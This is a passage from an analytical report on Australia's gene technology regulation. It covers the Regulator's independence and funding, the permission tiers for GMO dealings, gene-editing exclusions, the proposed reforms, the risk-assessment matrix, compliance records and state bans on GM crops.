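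States have some influence over licensing decisions, though they have no vote. The Regulator must ask for their advice on the draft assessment of any planned release and, for a commercial release, also while preparing the draft. If the Regulator still issues the licence, section 183A lets any state seek judicial review without having to show that the decision affects it. The court would consider only whether the Regulator acted lawfully. An applicant who disagrees with the decision can appeal on the merits to a tribunal that can substitute its own decision, but a state cannot.

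Ministers would have less success if they wanted the wheat approved against the Regulator's judgment. They can give the Regulator further reasons to refuse a licence, but they cannot remove the reasons based on safety. Under section 56 the Regulator must be satisfied that the risks can be managed before issuing a licence, and a principle on a newly added subject may not weaken the protection of health or the environment.

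Ministers can also apply gentler pressure. White (2026), the responsible Commonwealth minister, sent the current Regulator, Raj Bhula, a Statement of Expectations on 19 January. In it, White acknowledges the Regulator's independence and mentions no application. White asks the office to cut duplication, streamline its processes and align with regulators abroad "without compromising core regulatory protections", and to publish a reply explaining how it will do so. These requests favour lighter and quicker regulation, and only one of the nine governments signed the letter. The letter does not affect whether a given licence is lawful, but a Regulator could hardly ignore it when deciding how the office spends its time.

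### Appointment, money and confidential files

The Governor-General appoints the Regulator for three to five years, once five of the nine governments agree. People are ineligible if they have a financial interest in a company whose main business is gene technology, or have worked for one in the previous two years. Dismissing the Regulator for misbehaviour or incapacity also requires five governments to agree. Some events, such as bankruptcy or 14 days' absence without leave, end the appointment without a vote.

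Ministers cannot dismiss a Regulator over an unpopular licence, but a Regulator who wanted another term would again need the agreement of five governments. Under section 121, the Commonwealth minister can fill a vacancy with an acting Regulator without the states' agreement, so a long vacancy would considerably weaken the states' control.

The office depends on the Commonwealth for its staff and most of its money. The secretary of the health department supplies the staff, who are public servants, and the Department of Finance's *Office of the Gene Technology Regulator* classes the office as internal to the health department. States pay for their own advice on applications, their own prosecutions and their share of policy work. The Commonwealth reimburses them for tasks that the Regulator delegates to their officials.

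Until 2026 the Commonwealth paid for everything else. *Cost Recovery and Sustainable Funding of the GT Regulatory Scheme*, from the Regulator's office, sets out an extra $6.8 million over four years from July 2026 and a gradual move to charging users for part of the cost. Fees would make the office less dependent on one government's budget but more dependent on the organisations it regulates. Section 30 does not protect a Regulator against a shortage of staff, so a government that wanted slower or less thorough scrutiny could get it by leaving the office short of staff, without giving any direction.

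State agencies can also see the confidential information in applications. An applicant can ask the Regulator to keep trade secrets and other valuable information from the public and competitors, but the Agreement entitles state agencies to all the information in an application for their work under the scheme. An official who leaks confidential information faces up to two years in prison under the Commonwealth Act, and each state agreed to create a criminal penalty for its own people. The Regulator normally has to refuse confidentiality for the location of a field trial, because the neighbours may need to know.

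### Answering to parliament

Each Australian government answers to its own voters through its own parliament. Saunders and Le Roy argue that agreements between governments interfere with this accountability, and that design changes since the High Court's rulings have reduced the problem but not removed it. In this scheme, ministers settle the text of a bill before it reaches a parliament, and each government promises to try to pass it unamended. Under clause 43, governments also try to stop their parliaments from disallowing rules that the ministers have issued. A voter in Melbourne who objects to an amendment may learn that Victoria's minister opposed it, lost the vote and introduced it anyway. Most of the six ministers who voted for it answer to parliaments that the voter does not elect.

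Defenders can correctly reply that the parliaments keep the last word, as Western Australia's record proves, but a parliament that uses its freedom undoes the uniformity that the scheme exists to provide. Members must therefore choose between accepting the text and damaging the scheme. A better reply is that parliaments seldom control governments as closely as the objection assumes. Saunders and Le Roy themselves note that a majority in the House of Representatives very rarely goes against the government. They add that governments have usually lacked a Senate majority since 1949, so the loss of parliamentary control is greatest where an upper house might otherwise have rewritten the bill. The senators of 2000, who wanted a statutory authority instead of a single Regulator, were in that position.

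Parliament can scrutinise individual licences more easily than decisions of the Ministers' Meeting. The Regulator reports every year on licences, breaches and inspections, the minister must table the report in both houses, and each state gets a copy. Under section 137 the Regulator can also have a report tabled in either house at any time, without asking a minister. The Act places no such reporting duty on the Ministers' Meeting. It publishes communiqués, but a member of parliament who wants to know how a minister voted has to ask that minister.

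## What is prohibited and how permission is given

The Regulator's authority over a laboratory or a farm rests on a criminal offence. Under section 32 of the Act, it is illegal to knowingly deal with a GMO unless the dealing is licensed, listed in the regulations as exempt or as low-risk work that needs only a notification, covered by an emergency determination by the minister, or entered on the GMO Register, a list of dealings that anyone may carry out. The Federal Register of Legislation gives the maximum penalty as two years in prison, or five if the offence causes, or is likely to cause, significant damage and the offender intended this or was reckless about it. A lesser offence in section 33 carries only a fine, but the prosecution need not prove that the person knew the work was unauthorised. Both offences require the person to have known that the organism was a GMO, so a farmer who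 unwittingly grows stray modified seed commits neither.

The Regulator does not approve every dealing individually. *Operations of the Gene Technology Regulator Annual Report 2024–25* (OGTR, 2025) lists 238 licences in force on 30 June 2025, alongside 3,077 current low-risk dealings that the Regulator had not individually approved. The number of exempt dealings is unknown because nobody has to report them. An applicant can ask for a licence that covers a named person, a class of people or everybody, which is how a farmer can plant a crop under a seed company's licence.

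### From exempt work to commercial release

Exempt dealings carry the least risk. The regulations list them by kind, and a researcher whose experiment matches the list can begin without asking or telling anyone, as long as the work involves no intentional release. The list includes low-risk changes to *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that biologists have long studied, and much routine gene copying in harmless laboratory microbes, in vessels of up to 25 litres. Each kind of work is checked in advance, when governments settle the list, and the Regulator can review whether it still belongs there, according to the Federal Register of Legislation. Work that falls just outside the list is not exempt, so a researcher who misreads the list has no permission.

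Notifiable low-risk dealings also have a published list, but here an Institutional Biosafety Committee, rather than the researcher, must confirm that the work fits it. A research organisation runs its own committee or shares one with others. The committee also checks that the work is not on a separate list of exclusions. Work with a laboratory mouse that has an altered gene typically qualifies, but a mouse whose modification could make it produce an infectious agent needs a licence. The committee records who has the training to do the work and which facilities suit it. Under the Australian Government's regulations, the permission lasts at most five years, and the work must normally take place in a facility that the Regulator has certified.

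The Regulator hears about these projects after a committee has passed them. The organisation has until 30 September of the following financial year to notify the Regulator, which might not learn until September 2025 about a project passed in July 2024. Organisations sent 751 notifications in 2024–25.

Contained work that matches neither list needs a licence from the Regulator. Before issuing one, the Regulator must prepare a risk assessment and risk management plan. The time limit is 90 working days. The Regulator must also decide whether the applicant is a suitable person to hold a licence, considering relevant convictions, any health or environmental licence that a government has suspended or revoked, and the applicant's capacity to meet the licence conditions. In February 2025 the University of Melbourne received a contained licence to study gene drives in *Plasmodium*, the parasite that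 causes malaria. A gene drive raises the odds that offspring inherit a particular piece of DNA, so it could spread a genetic change through a wild population.

Contained licences can also cover work outside a laboratory. Of the 32 that the Regulator issued in 2024–25, 15 were for clinical trials. The reasoning is that a modified virus that stays inside the patient does not reach the environment.

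Anyone who intends to release the organism into the open environment needs a release licence, even if the release is fenced and lasts one season. For a limited experiment of this kind, the Regulator can skip the early round of advice required for a commercial release, and has 150 working days to decide, or 170 if the risks may be significant. The public has at least 30 days to comment on the draft assessment of any release, or at least 50 if the risks may be significant. Eleven of the 12 release licences issued in 2024–25 were for limited experiments, including Australia's first field trials of plants that make dairy proteins, which used canola and safflower. The other allows the company Intervet to sell a puppy vaccine containing a weakened, modified parvovirus.

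Refusals are rare. From 2001 to June 2025 the office received 948 applications for contained and release licences. It lists ten as not approved, a category that includes applications it stopped considering, and applicants withdrew 138. The Regulator may discuss an application with the applicant before considering it, and some of those who withdrew had presumably learned that they were likely to fail. The totals alone cannot show whether refusals are rare for this reason or because the Regulator is lenient.

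The Regulator can issue an inadvertent dealings licence, lasting up to 12 months, so that someone who acquires a GMO by accident can dispose of it legally. Without a licence, a person who discovers GM maize in a grain shipment could commit an offence by driving it to an incinerator, because they now know what it is. The risks must still be manageable, but the Regulator does not have to prepare a full plan or judge whether the holder is suitable. In December 2024 the Regulator issued a licence covering anyone who inadvertently came into possession of GM maize.

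In an emergency, the minister decides whether to give permission, and the Regulator advises on the risks and monitors compliance. This power is meant for products like the modified horse flu vaccine that Western Australian officials used as their example. The minister made no emergency determination in 2024–25, and none was in force.

The GMO Register is for dealings already carried out under licence. The Regulator may add a dealing after concluding that its risks are minimal and that anyone could carry it out safely without a licence. In 2024–25 the Regulator added a glyphosate-tolerant canola that had been approved under a commercial licence for more than 20 years. It was the first broadacre crop (one grown over large areas) on the Register. Parliament receives each new entry but cannot disallow it.

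### How one office covers the country's laboratories

The Regulator can leave so many projects to committees because the office has already approved the organisations and the buildings. An organisation that does licensed work must be accredited, which requires access to a properly constituted and resourced biosafety committee. At 30 June 2025, 221 organisations were accredited, of which 52 per cent were universities, hospitals, government bodies and other mainly publicly funded institutions.

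The Regulator certifies individual laboratories, glasshouses and animal houses to one of four levels of physical containment, based on the strength of the building, its equipment and the working practices inside. Level 1 is for the least dangerous organisms and level 4 for the most. There were 2,309 certified facilities in mid-2025, of which 1,381 were level 2 laboratories and only five were at level 4. More than four fifths of the 941 approvals the Regulator gave in 2024–25 concerned these facilities, and most of those were changes to existing certificates.

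The arrangement relies on organisations to police themselves. Inspectors visited 128 certified facilities in 2024–25. High-containment facilities generally need an inspection before each three-year renewal, but at that rate an ordinary facility would receive a routine compliance inspection about once every 19 years. The office also assessed 98 reports of possible breaches, and such reports are its main source of information about places it does not visit.

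A university committee can only decide whether a project matches a kind of work that governments have already classed as low-risk. It cannot approve anything else, however safe the project seems. This limit partly answers witnesses who doubted in 2000 that researchers would judge their own risks strictly enough. The committee could still misclassify a project, by mistake or to please a colleague, and because the timetable for notifications is slow, the Regulator might not see the error for more than a year. An inspector can demand the committee's record at any time, but might not think to do so.

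### Process triggers and product triggers

A process trigger brings a thing under regulation because of how it was made, while a product trigger depends on its traits, such as whether a plant makes a toxin or tolerates a weedkiller. Australia uses a process trigger. In April 2025, for example, the Regulator licensed Doherty Clinical Trials to use an influenza virus in a study. The virus had a natural genome and would not have been a GMO if it had come from a patient, but it needed a release licence because scientists had built it with gene technology.

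The argument for a process trigger, which regulates work according to the method used, is strongest at the start of a project. Developers know their method from the first day but may need years to learn what the organism will do, so they can tell whether the rule applies before anyone has identified the dangerous traits. A process trigger also suits people who object to the technique itself, as many did when Parliament debated the Act.

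Supporters of a product trigger reply that hazards come from traits. Breeders have used chemicals to cause mutations that make canola tolerate certain weedkillers. Pollen from that canola can carry the tolerance to weedy relatives, much as pollen from a GM crop can, but the breeder did not need a licence from the Regulator. A process trigger therefore misses some hazards and adds cost to work that poses little risk.

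The scheme is only partly process-based. The method used to modify an organism determines whether an assessment is required, but the assessment concerns the product. When assessing an application, the Regulator has to consider the parent organism, the effect of the modification, the potential to spread or cause harm, and any advantage over related organisms.

### Gene editing and the missing template

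Gene editing has made the trigger harder to defend, because it can produce changes that also arise in nature. In the best-known tool, CRISPR/Cas9, a guide molecule takes an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell repairs the break. When the repair is unguided, the cell often loses or adds a few letters of DNA, which may disable the gene. Biologists call this SDN-1, after "site-directed nuclease", the general name for such enzymes. The scientist can also supply a template, a piece of DNA that guides the repair, to make a small planned change (SDN-2) or insert a longer sequence (SDN-3).

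In 2019, after a technical review by the Regulator, the government amended the regulations so that SDN-1 organisms are not GMOs. One argument for the exclusion is that cells make similar repair errors after natural damage, and breeders have long caused them with radiation and chemicals. But the exclusion does not limit the number of cuts, and no outside body has to check for unintended changes elsewhere in the genome. A Senate motion to disallow the amendments failed.

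The exclusion of SDN-1 organisms remains in force, although one published article reports its repeal. The Australian Government's *Gene Technology Amendment (Minor Measures) Regulations 2025* (2025) changed two other items in the list of organisms that are not GMOs but did not change the SDN-1 item. OGTR's *Overview* (2025), a guide to the law after those changes, confirms that SDN-1 organisms are not GMOs.

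For example, a wheat breeder may want to make wheat resistant to mildew by disabling one gene. The breeder first inserts the gene for Cas9 into a wheat plant. That plant is a GMO, and working with it requires permission through one of the usual routes. Cas9 cuts the target gene, and a faulty repair disables it. Some of the plant's offspring inherit the disabled gene without the Cas9 gene. These offspring are not GMOs, so the breeder can sell their seed without telling the Regulator. If the breeder had instead put the finished Cas9 protein into the wheat cells, none of the plants would have been GMOs.

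If the breeder uses a template to copy a one-letter variant from a wild relative of wheat, the result is a GMO, and so are its descendants that inherit the change. According to the OGTR, this is true however few letters change, and even if the same sequence occurs in plants that could cross with wheat. Base editing, in which a disabled Cas9 carries another enzyme that changes single letters, also produces GMOs. Because regulation depends closely on the method used, a tiny, familiar change can be regulated while a large deletion is not.

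Developers have to work out for themselves whether the gene technology rules cover their work. Other regulators, such as those for food or pesticides, may still regulate an SDN-1 crop, depending on its traits and use.

### The proposed risk tiers

The reform that ministers endorsed in 2021 keeps the process trigger but changes how work is authorised. The present system sorts licences mainly by whether the organism leaves containment, so a familiar wheat trial falls in the same broad class as a trial of something entirely new. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's consultation paper *Gene Technology Amendment Regulations* (2026) describes dividing work more finely by risk. Licences would remain the default. A new GMO permit would cover work for which standard conditions already exist, and low-risk notifications would expand to include some work that now needs a licence. Exempt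 dealings would be renamed non-notifiable dealings and would include a new class for some therapies that use modified human cells.

| Work | Permission now | Permission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Breeding a modified laboratory mouse | Committee assessment, then notification | Much the same |
| Field trial of modified wheat | Licence, 150 or 170 working days | Permit, if the species and trait qualify |
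| Selling a modified veterinary vaccine | Licence, 255 working days | Notification before supply, if the veterinary medicines authority has authorised it |
| Importing bulk GM grain for processing | Contained licence, 90 working days | Notification before import, with a biosecurity permit |
| Releasing an organism with a gene drive | Licence, 255 working days, or less for a limited trial | Licence, 400 working days |

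Under the proposal, an applicant for the wheat trial would gain from having the conditions set in advance. At present the Regulator writes an individual risk assessment, puts it out for comment and then sets conditions, many of which resemble those of earlier trials. Under the new process, the applicant would check that the rules list wheat as an eligible species and do not exclude the new trait, and then apply for a permit. The Regulator would assess the applicant's suitability. The conditions would cover matters such as the distance from other crops, a ban on using the harvest in food, and monitoring of the site afterwards. An applicant who wanted to harvest in a way the conditions did not allow could still apply for a licence.

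The public would lose its chance to comment on that trial. For licences, too, the Regulator would have to consult the public only about novel organisms outside containment that are not medicines. An organism would count as novel if its parent species or new trait was novel. These changes would save time, and comments on the tenth near-identical wheat trial probably add little. But a person who lives beside a trial may care more about its location than its novelty, and the standard conditions would be in place before that person knew about the trial.

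Some work, which the consultation paper calls designated dealings, would always need a licence, however the other classes are worded. It includes work with gene drives and with animals whose modification lets them give rise to infectious agents. Regulations would define the classes, while the Regulator would gain the power to make rules on matters such as eligible species and standard conditions. The paper lists only the Regulator as approving those rules, so changing them would apparently not need the six votes that the governments require to change the regulations.

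The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Draft Gene Technology Amendment Bill* would also widen the prohibition by making use, supply and storage dealings in their own right. At present, the use or supply of a GMO counts only when it is part of another dealing, such as growing or importing. Under the draft, a laboratory that finished a project and left modified samples in the freezer would need permission to keep them there. To avoid duplication, the Regulator would not have to consider risks that another regulator already handles, such as the danger a gene therapy poses to the patient.

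Under the proposal, the Regulator could add some gene-edited plants that are still GMOs to the Register on its own initiative, and anyone could then grow them without a licence. The proposal covers plants with deletions, with genes from the same or a closely related species, or with certain natural sequences from *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that inserts its own DNA into plants. The wheat with the copied letter might qualify. Its legal status would still depend on the breeder's method, but the kind of change would decide whether it needed a licence, which is much closer to what supporters of a product trigger want.

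The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing reported that most of the 50 submissions supported the main elements of the proposed changes, including the tiers and permits. Many respondents were regulated bodies with an interest in quicker approval. Some respondents wanted more clarity about which gene-edited plants would go on the Register, and some thought 12 months was too short to prepare. The bill had not yet reached the Commonwealth Parliament when the department set out the next steps, so applicants still use the existing classes.

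## How the Regulator assesses risk

Every licence for contained work or a release depends on a risk assessment and risk management plan, in which the Regulator's staff set out how the work could cause harm and what the licence holder must do about it. They follow OGTR's *Risk Analysis Framework 2013* (2013), which adapts a general international standard on risk management to living organisms. The office revised the framework every two to four years until 2013 and still uses that edition, although it promises periodic reviews in its science strategy (OGTR, 2024).

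### Comparing the organism with its parent

Assessors compare the modified organism with its unmodified parent and count only the risk that the modification adds, because the Act is concerned with risks that gene technology creates. If ordinary canola already grows as a weed on roadsides, a modified canola that does so to the same extent adds no risk. The comparison also lets assessors use experience from outside gene technology. For example, breeders can produce drought-tolerant wheat with radiation, chemicals or ordinary crosses, and the behaviour of those plants helps predict how a genetically modified one would behave.

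The Regulator still considers the dangers of the parent organism when choosing precautions. A dangerous virus remains dangerous after a harmless modification, so the modified version normally stays in the high-containment laboratory that the original virus needs.

Comparing a modified organism with its parent works less well when there is no obvious parent. Scientists have altered some vaccine viruses so heavily that the natural species is a poor basis for comparison, and synthetic biology can combine parts of several organisms. When no parent is suitable, assessors rate the harm itself instead of the increase in harm.

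The comparison also includes the surrounding environment, which changes over time. Cotton growers once sprayed insecticide many times a season. On Bollgard II, an insect-resistant GM cotton, they used 85 per cent less of the active ingredient, and the mix of insects in cotton-growing areas changed. Assessors now use those fields as the baseline for the next GM cotton. This is realistic, but a long series of approvals could change the landscape substantially without a large change appearing in any single assessment.

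### Scenarios and ratings

The assessors then write risk scenarios. Each describes a chain of events through which a new property of the organism could cause a particular harm to people or the environment. They find scenarios through checklists, brainstorming, earlier assessments and overseas experience. The law also lists points they must cover, such as toxicity, the ability to spread and the transfer of genes to other organisms.

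Assessors drop most scenarios without assessing them further. They drop a scenario if the harm would not come from gene technology, if no plausible and observable chain of events leads to the harm, or if a first look at its likelihood and seriousness suggests that the scenario is not substantive. In one example from the framework, researchers proposed almost 200 scenarios for an imaginary herbicide-tolerant canola. When the Regulator assessed two real herbicide-tolerant canolas for commercial release in 2003, it found only four scenarios substantive.

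For each scenario that remains, the assessors rate the consequence and the likelihood. Harm to people is marginal if there is little or no extra illness, minor if the illness is readily treatable, intermediate if it needs specialised treatment, and major if it is severe or widespread and generally untreatable. Environmental harm has a parallel scale. For example, if a modified plant crowds out desirable ones, the harm is minor if it stops fewer than a tenth of them from establishing and major if it stops more than half. Likelihood runs from "highly unlikely" (only in very rare circumstances) to "highly likely" (in most circumstances). The assessors combine the two ratings using a matrix.

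| Harm, if it happens | Chance: highly unlikely | Chance: unlikely | Chance: likely | Chance: highly likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Negligible | Negligible | Low | Low |
| Minor | Negligible | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Intermediate | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Major | Moderate | Moderate | High | High |

A negligible risk needs no action, and a low risk may justify precautions beyond standard practice. A moderate risk requires precautions that have been shown to work. A high risk is unacceptable unless the precautions are highly practical and effective.

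Only three of the sixteen combinations of likelihood and harm rate as negligible, and a major harm never rates below moderate, however unlikely it is. This is less strict than it looks, because assessors have already set most scenarios aside by this stage. They normally drop a scenario whose chance is close to zero, although they are supposed to take care where the harm would be extreme. In many cases, then, the early judgment about which scenarios are substantive matters most.

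The office uses words instead of probabilities because it seldom has the data to estimate them. Many of the organisms are new, ecosystems have too many interacting parts, and there is no record of past harm to count. The office acknowledges in its framework that words such as "unlikely" are vague, that two assessors may choose different ones, and that experts bring their own biases. It relies on internal review and outside advice to limit these problems.

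### From ratings to licence conditions

The risk management plan deals with any risk that needs treatment. The office prefers preventing harm to repairing it, and it tries to break the chain of events that could lead to harm in more than one place. For example, a licence holder moving modified seed must normally pack it in two containers and must also clean up any spill, so a split bag does not by itself start a weed problem. The office tends to be cautious where data are uncertain, so it bases the distance between a trial and other crops on the whole range over which pollen travels, not the median.

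Extra precautions can also create risks. A chainmail glove protects a laboratory worker from needles but makes the hand clumsier, which may lead to more spills. In the plan, the Regulator may therefore find some of an applicant's proposed controls unnecessary.

### A commercial canola and a small trial

In 2015 the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred Australia applied to release Optimum GLY, a canola that tolerates glyphosate. It wanted to grow the canola in every canola region, subject to state laws restricting GM crops, and sell it for food and animal feed, according to *OGTR Receives License Application for Commercial Release of GM Canola* (2015) by ISAAA, a not-for-profit organisation that reports on crop biotechnology.

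The Regulator has 255 working days, about a year, to decide on a commercial release. Before drafting the plan, it seeks views on what the plan should cover from the technical committee, the states and territories, federal agencies, the environment minister and relevant local councils. It consults them all again on the draft, which is also open to public comment.

For example, suppose Pioneer's canola flowers beside a weedy relative. For the new gene to cause harm by spreading, pollen must fertilise the weed, the hybrid seed must survive and grow into fertile plants, those plants must do better than their neighbours, and they must spread far enough to matter. Glyphosate tolerance would help the hybrids only where someone sprays glyphosate. If each of the four steps had a one in ten chance of happening, and the steps were independent, the chance of all four happening would be one in 10,000.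 But a national crop creates a vast number of opportunities for the first step, so assessors also have to consider the scale of the release.

An assessor might rate this harm as minor, since farmers could kill the weed in other ways, and as "highly unlikely". The matrix then gives a negligible risk. Changing only the likelihood to "unlikely" would raise the risk to low, and the Regulator might then add precautions. These ratings are illustrative, not the Regulator's own.

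OGTR completed its *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan for DIR 139* (2016) in March of that year. The Regulator had issued the licence by 6 April, about eight months after news of the application, as ISAAA's *Australian OGTR Issues License for Commercial Release of Herbicide Tolerant GM Canola* (2016) reported. The licence allowed Pioneer's canola to be grown throughout Australia and sold into general commerce. The national food regulator had separately approved its use in food.

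A licence this broad leaves little room for physical controls, so its conditions mainly require the holder to provide information. Every release plan requires a reliable test for identifying the organism. The holder must tell the Regulator about new evidence of risk, unintended effects and breaches of the conditions. The Regulator may require a company to collect data after a commercial release, and can change, suspend or cancel the licence if the data are worrying.

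A field trial has much tighter limits. In May 2025 the Regulator licensed the University of Adelaide to grow canola modified for increased photosynthesis, two months after publishing the draft plan for comment. OGTR's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan for DIR 212* (2025) covers this as a limited and controlled release, meaning an experiment restricted in place and time. Such trials typically have isolation distances, restrictions on access and checks after harvest for stray plants. Assessors first assume that the applicant's proposed controls will work, then test that assumption in the risk management plan. The risk rating therefore applies to the plant grown within those limits. An earlier canola trial posed negligible risks and needed no specific risk treatment, according to ISAAA's *Australian OGTR Approves Field Trial of GM Canola*, but that finding would not by itself support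 selling the seed.

### Committees and the public

The Gene Technology Technical Advisory Committee has the larger role in licensing. The Regulator must consult it on every release and may consult it on contained work. The committee met seven times in 2024–25. Its 14 members were mostly university and hospital scientists, and the layperson's seat went to a farmer who also directed an agricultural research collaboration.

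The Gene Technology Ethics and Community Consultative Committee met once that year. The committee gives general advice, and the Regulator does not have to consult it on any licence application. In 2024–25 it worked on guidance for communicating about gene technology. The minister appoints both committees, and according to OGTR (2026) new three-year memberships began after appointments in December 2025.

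This arrangement gives scientific objections, but not ethical ones, a fixed route into each decision. The Regulator can act on public comments only if they concern health or the environment. The invitation to comment in OGTR's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan (consultation version) for DIR 212* (2025) listed food safety and labelling, farm chemicals, marketing and trade as matters for other authorities. The office also surveys wider opinion. In 2024, 53 per cent of people supported using gene technology in food.

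### Approvals, inspections and breaches

The OGTR figures below cover the period from the start of the scheme to June 2025. The categories do not add up exactly to the number of applications received, so any percentages would be approximate.

| Applications | Release licences | Contained licences |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 214 | 734 |
| Approved | 188 | 585 |
| Withdrawn | 19 | 119 |
| Refused, or not considered to the end | 7 | 3 |
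| Under consideration | 5 | 7 |

The Regulator made every licence decision in 2024–25 within the legal time limit. The limit excludes time the Regulator spends waiting for an applicant to supply information, so a company may wait much longer than 255 working days for a decision that counts as on time. Nobody appealed against a decision that year.

The number of certified facilities inspected rose from 40 in 2021–22 (OGTR, *Operations of the Gene Technology Regulator Annual Report 2021–22*, 2022) to 128 in 2024–25, though the pandemic makes the earlier year a weak baseline. Four of the 128 were at the highest containment level. Inspections also cluster by organisation. The 22 facilities in OGTR's *Quarterly activities report for April–June 2025* (2025) all belonged to the University of Sydney or a defence research agency. The total number of visits in 2024–25 is uncertain because that year's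 annual report gives 243 but itemises only 145.

Field trials receive closer attention. Inspectors visited 13 sites in 2024–25, and 31 were in operation at the start of that year. Eight of the 31 were current trials. At the other 23, the trial had ended and the licence holder was watching for regrowth.

In 2024–25 the office found that the holders of nine licences had not met their licence conditions. Most of the failures involved paperwork, training or late reports. CSIRO moved freezers of modified organisms between two top-level containment facilities without telling the Regulator in advance. The University of Queensland let untrained people handle and dispose of organisms modified to make tick toxins, and could not produce a record of the disposal. The failure closest to an escape was at a Monsanto trial of canola that tolerates the weedkiller dicamba. Eight stray plants flowered after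 the harvest, although the licence required Monsanto to destroy such plants before they flowered. The company reported the plants and destroyed them before they set seed, and the related crop within a kilometre had already finished flowering.

The office concluded that none of these failures had created additional risk or caused harm. It responded with reminders and required some licence holders to change their procedures. Monsanto also had to inspect its site more often. Another 87 findings came from only 18 certified facilities and were mostly about working practices and the buildings.

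The office calls a failure a breach of licence only after an investigation has proved it, and it opened no investigations in 2024–25, so these failures are not formally breaches. It prefers what it calls cooperative compliance, which relies on education before punishment. This probably encourages organisations to report their own mistakes, which is how the Monsanto, CSIRO and Queensland cases came to light. It also makes the number of proven breaches a poor measure of how well people follow the rules.

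In 2005–06, the national audit office's *Regulation by the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator* examined how the Regulator's office handled applications and whether it managed selected aspects of its work efficiently and effectively. The auditors expressly gave no opinion on whether the structure of the regime was appropriate or the scientific judgments were sound. The audit is therefore evidence about administration, and cannot be used to rebut critics who think the Regulator approves the wrong things.

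### Can the Regulator trust applicants' data?

The Regulator draws its evidence from the scientific literature, expert advice and the applicant. There may be little literature on a new modification, so much of the data comes from the applicant, who has the most to gain. The Regulator can decline to consider an incomplete application, ask for more information, and compare the results with overseas assessments. Assessors give most weight to studies that follow international protocols and to experiments with the organism itself in Australian conditions. These checks are better at catching weak data than selective data, because assessors cannot consider an unfavourable experiment that nobody has submitted.

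The Regulator can also commission research. In 2024–25 the research it reported consisted of two updated reference documents on crops and a survey of public attitudes. An office with 54 staff could not repeat every applicant's experiments. But only one of that year's 12 release licences was commercial, so the office might be able to pay an independent laboratory to repeat the most important tests for commercial releases.

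Experience after release is a further check, but a weak one unless someone is looking for problems. When the Regulator proposed in 2022 to add glyphosate-tolerant canola to the GMO Register, there had been no reports of harm from it, according to ISAAA's *Australia's OGTR Invites Public Comments on Proposal to Include GM Canola*. The framework ranks an absence of reported problems as the second least reliable kind of evidence, just above unsubstantiated statements. A new risk assessment also supported the proposal.

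### Is the scheme precautionary?

Section 4 of the Act contains a version of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. This version is weaker than many campaigners would like because it covers the environment but not human health, takes account of cost, and allows precautions without requiring the Regulator to refuse an uncertain application.

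Other parts of the scheme do more to encourage caution. Nobody may begin licensed work until the Regulator is satisfied that the risks can be managed, so doubt counts against the applicant. Development usually moves from the laboratory to small trials and then to commercial release, and evidence from each stage informs the next. Critics of precaution argue that excessive controls delay useful products and make decisions arbitrary when nobody can describe how the feared harm would happen.

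The Regulator drops any scenario without a plausible chain of events, but supporters of precaution worry most about harms that nobody has yet imagined, which cannot be written down as scenarios. Containment during the early stages protects against those harms too, because it works whether or not anyone has foreseen them. Once a crop is grown commercially, that protection is gone and the Regulator depends on noticing problems in time. This seems a reasonable risk for canola, which has a long record in the field, but it would be a much worse one for an organism designed to spread through wild populations.

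### Few refusals and no benefits

In 24 years, the Regulator refused or did not finish considering seven release applications. This low number is weak evidence of leniency, because the legal test makes refusals unlikely. The test is whether conditions can make the risks manageable, and for a small trial the Regulator can nearly always require another fence or a shorter season. A better measure of strictness would be how often the Regulator imposes tougher conditions than the applicant proposed, but the annual figures do not show that.

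The Regulator does not consider benefits, trade, prices, or social or cultural effects. The Act's purpose is to protect health, safety and the environment, and its definition of the environment omits the social, economic and cultural matters that appear in the main federal environment law. Other bodies deal with some of the excluded matters. For instance, the pesticides authority considers the effect of chemical residues on trade, and states can restrict crops for marketing reasons.

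The Regulator does not weigh benefits, which both opponents and supporters of GM crops can object to. Opponents can point out that a crop that benefits only the company selling it gets a licence if its risks are manageable, and supporters that a crop that could save many lives gets no credit for doing so. The case for leaving benefits out is that applicants would supply the estimates and would have an incentive to inflate them. A Regulator who weighed jobs and exports against safety would also be making political choices that ministers are better placed to defend.

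The separation of risk from benefit is incomplete, because judgments of harm depend partly on benefit. The framework notes that people may consider a severe side-effect harmful in a cold remedy but accept it in a cancer drug. In an emergency, the law explicitly includes benefits: officials must advise the minister on a GMO's risks and on how useful it would be against the threat before the minister can approve it without a licence.

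## State bans on genetically modified crops

The Regulator is not allowed to consider trade, so the states decide whether a crop would harm their markets. Between 2001 and 2004, five of the six states and the Australian Capital Territory banned some or all GM crops. Tranter's *An appraisal of the operation of the Gene Technology Act 2000* lists these bans and the Act's lack of an economic or marketing test among the critical issues in its early years.

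### How the law makes room for a ban

Section 16 allows state laws, including bans on GM crops, to operate alongside the Commonwealth Act. A federal licence lifts the federal prohibition but does not oblige a state to allow the crop. When the Regulator licensed Pioneer's canola nationwide in 2016, South Australia and Tasmania still had bans. A South Australian farmer who sowed the canola under that licence would have broken state law while complying with Commonwealth law.

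Paragraph (aa) of section 21 lets the ministers recognise state crop zones in a policy principle. In the text on the Federal Register of Legislation, it covers areas designated to preserve the identity of GM crops, non-GM crops or both "for marketing purposes". Preserving a crop's identity means keeping it separate from other crops so that a seller can truthfully tell a buyer what it is. The lettering suggests that the drafters added paragraph (aa) after writing the rest, which would be consistent with Tasmania's complaint in 2000 that the bill gave states no right to opt out.

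The ministers discussed the subject at their first meeting, in May 2002. Young (2002), in *States flex their muscles over GM-free zones*, reported that they had endorsed the states' right to create crop zones. According to the National Gene Technology Scheme's *Policy principles* (2022), they only agreed to start work on a principle. Officials drafted it and sought public comment in May 2003. The ministers agreed to issue it on 31 July, and it appeared in the government gazette on 5 September.

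Bob Phelps, director of the campaign group GeneEthics, expected the principle to stop the Regulator licensing crops for GM-free zones. A spokesman for Western Australia's agriculture minister thought it merely formalised a right the states already had. The nationwide licence for Pioneer's canola suggests the spokesman was closer to the truth. According to Mondaq's *NSW lifts ban on genetically modified crops*, several states issued their bans in response to the principle, but Tasmania's ban predated it by two years, and New South Wales and Western Australia passed their Acts in the same year as the principle. The principle's main effect was probably political, because it recorded that all the governments accepted marketing zones as a legitimate part of the scheme.

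### Marketing grounds and safety grounds

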